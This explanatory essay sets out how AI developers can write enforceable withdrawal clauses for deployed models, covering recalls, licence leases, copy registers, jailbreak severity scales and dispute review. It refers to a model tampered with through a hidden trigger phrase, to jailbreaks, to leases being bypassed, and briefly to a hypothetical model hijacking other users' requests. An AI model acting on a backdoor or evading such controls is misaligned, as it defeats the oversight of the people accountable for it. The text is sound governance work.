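Old software usually stays useful while it becomes more dangerous. A Windows 10 computer was about as safe the day after support ended as the day before, but its risk grows as attackers find flaws that nobody repairs. Vendors can therefore announce an end date years ahead and let customers switch gradually. The insurer's tampered model, however, has been dangerous since delivery, so a long notice period only adds to the false claims.

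The difference isn't absolute, since new jailbreaks can also make an old model more dangerous. Disclosing a flaw can also quickly increase the risk of exploitation. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit Log4Shell within 72 hours of its announcement, according to ITPro. If a recall notice revealed the insurer's trigger phrase, dishonest claimants could use it before the insurer had read the notice.

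Ending support also puts much less pressure on customers to replace a model whose weights they hold than to replace an old version of Windows, on which new programs gradually stop working. The insurer's claims model can do its narrow job for years without its supplier, unlike Kaspersky's antivirus software, which needs regular updates.

The number of copies a withdrawal needs to reach depends on the danger. In a hypothetical case, 100 insurers each run a copy of the tampered model and lose the same amount of money per day. If they delete the copies at a steady pace over 60 days, the model runs for about 3,000 copy-days. If a remote stop disables 97 copies immediately and the other three run for a year, the total is about 1,100. The remote stop leads to much less loss, even though it reaches only 97% of the copies and the slow deletion eventually reaches all of them.

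Total copy-days are a poor measure of the chemistry model's risk, because one copy in the wrong hands could be enough to cause serious harm. The people who keep the model after a warning may also be the ones who want what it can do. Most owners who don't respond to a car recall are busy, unaware of it or unconvinced, and manufacturers can persuade many of them with a loan car and another letter. Reminders and temporary replacements would not persuade someone who had kept the model in order to make a weapon.

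## Writing a withdrawal clause that can be enforced

The best time for a developer to agree on a withdrawal clause with a customer is just before it delivers the model, when it has the most bargaining power. The clause sets out when the developer may take the model back and what each side must then do.

### A guide for developers and a toolkit for buyers

In a 2023 guide for developers of the most capable models, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sort the possible responses to a dangerous model into five groups. The last column of this table is an inference about copies whose weights the customer holds.

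| Group | Examples | On a delivered copy |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block an abusive user, or keep access only for approved ones | The customer has to do it |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | The customer has to do it, unless the software has a built-in cap |
| Capability limits | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop fine-tuning | The customer has to install the filter or change the settings |
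| Use limits | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off tools such as web browsing | The developer can ban a use but may not see a breach |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, destroy the weights, bar a relaunch until an independent review | The developer needs a licence lease or the customer's help |

A developer can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer might keep the model running only for approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous version until it had fixed the problem.

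O'Brien and colleagues propose agreeing these measures with customers in advance through a "deployment correction clause", which would protect the developer when it restricts or withdraws a model. They also want exceptions to any guaranteed uptime, so that a developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. A contract that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An 18-day suspension, about as long as Fable 5's, would cut that month's availability to 40%.

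The guide excludes models that anyone can download, because developers could not enforce most of the restrictions on them. Where a partner company holds the weights, the contract should oblige it to carry out the developer's decisions. O'Brien and colleagues leave open which ordinary contract terms might legally hinder this.

A later toolkit for companies negotiating with AI vendors contains a good example. Bridge and colleagues, most of them in-house lawyers at companies such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One, wrote the toolkit for the Intellectual Property Owners Association. One of its model terms lets a customer keep a fixed version for at least 12 months after general release. During that time the vendor may not replace or modify it in a way that materially affects the customer's use. Afterwards the vendor must give 90 days' notice before dropping support.

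This term has no exception for safety. If a developer accepted it and found in the third month that someone had tampered with the weights, it would have to keep the faulty version available or break the contract. Another term in the toolkit would probably require the developer to report the tampering within 24 hours, but the two sides would not have agreed what to do next. The toolkit sets out a customer's opening position, and a developer could fix the problem by asking for one more sentence that adds a safety exception.

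### Rating a jailbreak

A withdrawal clause should distinguish serious faults from minor ones. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 in June 2026, it complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
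| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws.

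After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the full scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It adds up the four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair exists, but cannot lower it.

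Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would now rate 0. If a developer suspends a model because of its capability gain, the contract should therefore set a date for scoring the jailbreak again.

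In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. A contract that refers to either proposal should name the version, since both may change.

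Parties can agree on a scale and still disagree about the facts. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same as Fable 5, which would put the bypass in the Amazon report at or near 0, but the government thought it serious enough to restrict the model.

The scale also covers only hacking. It has no score for a model that approves false insurance claims or misses sepsis, so a withdrawal clause must define its own, broader levels.

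### Trigger, proof and severity

The trigger for withdrawal should cover dangerous abilities, failed safeguards, harmful behaviour and tampering. It should include harm to third parties, which many current terms leave out, and it should apply even if the customer has done nothing wrong. The developer may also want a separate trigger for government orders.

The developer and customer will probably argue most about the standard of proof for withdrawal. The developer would prefer to rely on its own judgement, which is fast but lets it withdraw a model for almost any reason. The customer would prefer to require an independent finding first, but the model would keep running in the meantime. A "reasonable grounds" test is a workable compromise, and vendors already use a similar test in their copyright clauses.

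> The Developer may issue a Stop Notice if written evidence gives it reasonable grounds to believe that the Model is likely to cause serious harm to anyone, including people who are not its customers. It may do so even if the Customer has complied with this agreement.

The proof required can also depend on how easily the developer could undo the measure. A customer can restart a suspended model the next day, so reasonable grounds should be enough to suspend it. Deletion is harder to reverse, so the developer should first reproduce the fault and have someone outside the product team confirm it.

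| Level | Example | What the customer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A jailbreak that a new filter can block | Install the filter or a patched version | 14 days |
| Suspension | A claims model that may be approving false claims | Stop every copy and switch to the fallback | 24 hours |
| Recall | A chemistry model that can plan the production of a nerve agent | Stop every copy, then delete it | 4 hours to stop, 10 days to delete |

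These deadlines are only examples. A bank with staff on duty all night could meet a four-hour deadline, but a small manufacturer might not see the message until Monday.

### Who decides

The developer needs someone who can order a suspension at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight. The chief executive is asleep at five in the morning, but written instructions let the head of the security team shut the model down. They also mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any production line worker can pull to stop the line.

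Restarting a model can require approval from more people than suspending it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a vaccine or drug trial after a participant fell ill. In such cases, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review the recommendation. A developer could similarly let one manager suspend a model but require an outside reviewer to approve restarting it.

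Customers and outside researchers may find a fault before the developer does. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic now has a channel where anyone can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. A withdrawal clause could also let a customer report a suspected fault and require the developer to answer within a day or two.

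### Notice

A Stop Notice should identify the version, the level, the deadline and the fallback, and include any method the developer has for testing derivatives. Customers also need to know why they are losing the model, but details of a jailbreak or a trigger phrase could help an attacker. The developer can send a general explanation to all customers and give the details to one named security officer at each, under a duty of confidence.

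If the deadline is counted from when the customer reads the notice, a customer can gain time by ignoring its messages. If it is counted from when the developer sends the notice, an honest customer may miss the deadline because a spam filter caught the email. A fair compromise is to count from when the developer has both emailed two named people and telephoned a number the customer has promised to staff.

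O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first. They also suggest American consumer product recall rules as a guide to what a notice should contain.

An attacker could send a hospital a fake withdrawal notice to make it switch off its model. The developer should therefore sign each notice digitally, and the contract should give a phone number the customer can call to verify the notice.

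### Stopping, deleting and attesting

The clause should separate the duty to stop using the model from the duty to delete it. A customer can usually stop using a model within hours but may need days to find every backup. Deleting the backups is less urgent as long as nobody restores them.

Customers already ask vendors for something similar. The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues gives a vendor 30 days to delete a customer's data when the contract ends, and an officer of the vendor must certify the deletion on request. The vendor can keep data on routine backups for up to 90 more days, provided it restores that data only for disaster recovery. The toolkit also lists less obvious forms of the data, such as logs and caches, so deleting only the original files isn't enough.

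A developer can propose the same arrangement in reverse, and a customer that has just asked for it will struggle to call it unreasonable. The list would then cover fine-tunes, adapters, merged models and compressed copies. A recall should ban restoring old backups altogether, because disaster recovery could bring the dangerous model back.

> After a Recall Notice, the Customer must stop every copy and derivative of the Model within four hours and delete them within ten days, except for backups that it cannot delete separately. It must not restore those backups and must destroy them within 90 days. An officer of the Customer must sign a statement listing each copy, who deleted it and when, and any remaining backups. If the Customer asks for a review, it may keep one encrypted copy until the Expert decides, provided an independent custodian holds the key.

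The clause needs to define "derivative", most simply as any model that contains some of the original's weights. The customer could then keep its own training examples and test results, as well as a distilled model that passes a test for the fault.

### Copies, contractors and audits

The developer cannot send notices about copies it doesn't know exist, so the contract should require a register of where each copy runs, who operates it and which version it came from. The register can also record each copy's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the entry for a fine-tuned copy should also include the fingerprint of the version it was tuned from.

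If the developer keeps the register, it can act as soon as it finds a fault. But a bank or an army may not want to tell the developer where its systems are. Such a customer could keep the full register itself and tell the developer only the number of copies, their fingerprints and whom to call. After a Stop Notice, it would have to hand the full register to an auditor.

The developer is more likely to hear about contractors' copies of the weights if the contract allows them on conditions than if it forbids the customer to share the weights, because a customer that has broken a ban has a reason to hide the extra copy. The toolkit's licence for models on a customer's premises roughly amounts to a ban, since it bars sublicensing and covers only named systems.

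> The Customer may give a copy to a contractor only after adding it to the Register, and only if the contractor agrees in writing to obey Stop Notices sent by the Developer. The Developer may enforce that agreement directly.

Direct enforcement is important because the developer would otherwise have no contract with the contractor. If the insurer's contractor had signed an agreement allowing this, the developer could have sent the contractor the notice about the version for motor claims.

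Some customers buy from a vendor that built its product on another company's model. The toolkit requires the vendor to name that model. Customers need this information to tell whether a recall by the other company affects them. The vendor should also have to pass on any Stop Notice within a few hours of receiving it.

Audits check whether the register is accurate. The toolkit lets a customer audit its vendor's security once a year, and again after an incident. A developer could ask for audits on the same schedule, limited to the register and the deletion records. Many customers will refuse to let a supplier's staff into their data centre, so it is more realistic to ask for an independent auditor bound to secrecy.

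### Fallbacks, refunds and overrides

A customer with a working fallback has less reason to fight a withdrawal. The fallback can be an earlier model from the same developer, but that model may share the fault, so a customer in critical work should also have a fallback that doesn't use the developer's models, and should test both every year. The toolkit asks vendors for 90 days of help moving to another supplier when a contract ends, and customers could ask for the same after a recall.

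At a minimum, the developer should refund fees for the time the customer can't use the model. Bridge and colleagues point out that a refund is often inadequate for a customer that has built its systems around a model. But if the developer had to cover all of a customer's lost business, it might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model. It helps both sides if the contract sets the amount in advance, such as a refund plus up to three months' fees for switching costs.

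A recall that affects hundreds of customers could still be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers pool the risk, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The club would need rules denying payouts to members that had skimped on testing.

If the contract allows a local override for critical customers such as hospitals and power companies, it should name them from the start, because every customer will consider itself critical during a recall. Limiting the override to 72 hours would give a hospital time to bring in extra staff. The developer should be able to rule out the override in the Stop Notice if the fault affects the critical work itself.

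### A quick review

A customer that thinks a notice is unjustified should be able to challenge it without going to court. In Britain, either side of a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator rules on the dispute. A dispute over a model could follow the same process on a shorter timetable.

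> The Customer must obey a Stop Notice while it seeks a review. The Expert will see the Developer's evidence in confidence and decide within five working days whether to uphold the notice, reduce its level or cancel it. Both sides must follow the decision unless a court changes it.

The two sides should name the expert and a substitute in the contract, since they are unlikely to agree on anyone during a dispute. A specialist testing company could assess a jailbreak, but it should not depend on the developer for much of its income. For a fault in medical software, the contract could name a hospital engineer. The expert can inspect the nerve-agent prompts without the customer seeing them, so even the most dangerous findings can be checked.

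### If the developer or the customer fails

A bankrupt developer may have nobody left to send a Stop Notice or renew licence leases. Bridge and colleagues advise customers with on-premises models to arrange escrow, in which an independent company holds what the customer would need if the vendor failed. The same company could hold the developer's signing keys, the developer's copy of the register and the authority to issue Stop Notices. It could renew honest customers' leases and withdraw the model if someone found a fault. The developer should pay for several years of this service in advance, because it may stop paying if it goes bankrupt.

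If the customer fails, the people winding up the business should be able to use its register to find which machines to wipe before selling them. American law generally doesn't enforce a term that ends a contract because one side has gone bankrupt, so the trigger for withdrawal should still be the danger of the model. Even then, the developer may need the bankruptcy court's permission before it stops a copy from running.

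### An example with 400 customers

Suppose a developer has 400 customers for one model and counts each customer's use as one copy. Of these, 380 use hosted copies, 15 run connected systems on seven-day leases, and 5 run air-gapped systems with no lease. The developer finds a serious fault and issues a Recall Notice.

The developer shuts off the hosted copies within an hour, which stops 95% of the 400 copies. If the 15 leases expire at evenly spread times, about two more copies stop each day, even if their owners do nothing. By day seven, 395 copies (98.75%) have stopped. The other five run until someone at each site stops them, and the developer's only evidence of deletion is the customers' signed statements.

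Suppose customers have also exported 30 fine-tuned versions to their own machines, and ten of these are missing from the register. The result depends on whether the exported versions kept the lease.

| | No exported fine-tunes | 30 fine-tunes without leases | 30 fine-tunes with leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total copies | 400 | 430 | 430 |
| Stopped within an hour | 380 (95%) | 380 (88.4%) | 380 (88.4%) |
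| Stopped by day seven | 395 (98.75%) | 395 (91.9%) | 425 (98.8%) |
| Left to deletion and attestation | 5 (1.25%) | 35 (8.1%) | 5 (1.2%) |

Without leases, the number of copies whose removal depends on the customers rises from five to 35. The developer knows about only 25 of them. If the customers remove all 25 on time, the developer's register will show a completed recall while ten copies, or 2.3% of the true total, are still running.

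With leases, even the ten unregistered versions stop within a week if nobody has bypassed the check. A developer that allows exports should therefore export only encrypted versions that need a lease, rather than rely on the register alone.

Stopping 95% of copies in the first hour also depends on the cloud companies. If 100 of the 380 hosted customers use a platform whose contract has no matching clause, the developer can be sure of stopping only 280 copies in that hour, or 70% of the 400.

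### How the clause can fail

Most failures have an early sign that the developer could notice before it needs the clause.

| Failure | Early sign |
|---|---|
| The notice reaches nobody | A yearly test message gets no reply |
| The register is out of date | It hasn't changed for a year, although the customer has hired new contractors |
| A contractor never accepted the terms | The customer can't produce the signed agreement |
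| Someone has bypassed the lease | The customer reports bugs in a copy that stopped renewing months ago |
| The fallback does not work | The customer keeps postponing the rehearsal |
| A cloud company acts too slowly | A practice shutdown takes days |
| The officer signs without checking | The statement arrives within minutes and mentions no backups |
| The developer avoids the cost of a recall | Its staff keep rating faults just below the level that requires a refund |

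A yearly drill would expose several of these problems. The developer could send a practice notice, and each customer could stop one unimportant copy for an hour and switch to its fallback. Customers may object to the interruption, but a customer that can't spare one copy for an hour would have much more trouble in a real recall.

The last failure is harder for customers to detect because the developer assigns the ratings. The neutral expert could review a sample of these ratings each year, including some for faults that did not lead to a notice.

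### Safety as an excuse for an upgrade

The customer's strongest objection is that a developer could call an old model unsafe to force customers onto a newer one. The developer would save the cost of supporting the old version and may charge more for the new one. Every model has some faults, so a developer that wants to retire one can probably find evidence against it.

A refund alone does not remove the developer's incentive to withdraw a model and sell a more expensive replacement. Suppose a customer pays $50,000 a month and has four months left on its licence when the developer withdraws the model. The developer refunds $200,000 and offers a replacement at $80,000 a month. If the customer accepts, it pays $320,000 for the same four months, which is $120,000 more than the developer would have received without the withdrawal. A price freeze removes that gain by holding the replacement at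 $50,000 a month for those four months.

> The Developer may not issue a Stop Notice to save money or to move customers to a newer product. After a Recall Notice, the Customer may choose either a suitable replacement at the old price for the rest of the term, or a refund of unused fees and release from any minimum spend.

The developer should also have to treat everyone alike. If a model is too dangerous for one insurer, the developer should not keep selling it to another on the same terms, or run it in its own products without extra safeguards. If a customer has paid to keep a fixed version, the developer should try to repair that version, without changing anything else, before withdrawing it. Both rules give the developer less to gain from a false safety claim.

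If the expert finds that the developer had no reasonable grounds, the developer should restore the model, extend the licence by the time lost and pay the customer's switching costs. The developer should not face this penalty merely because a reasonable suspicion turned out to be wrong, or it would wait too long before acting on the next one.

A model might still have a real fault while its developer also has a commercial motive for withdrawing it. The developer could discover the fault in March, say nothing, and announce it in September when a new model goes on sale. Each notice should therefore state when the developer first learned of the fault, and the expert should be able to check that date against the developer's records. If the developer waited six months without a good reason, it should refund the fees for those months as well.
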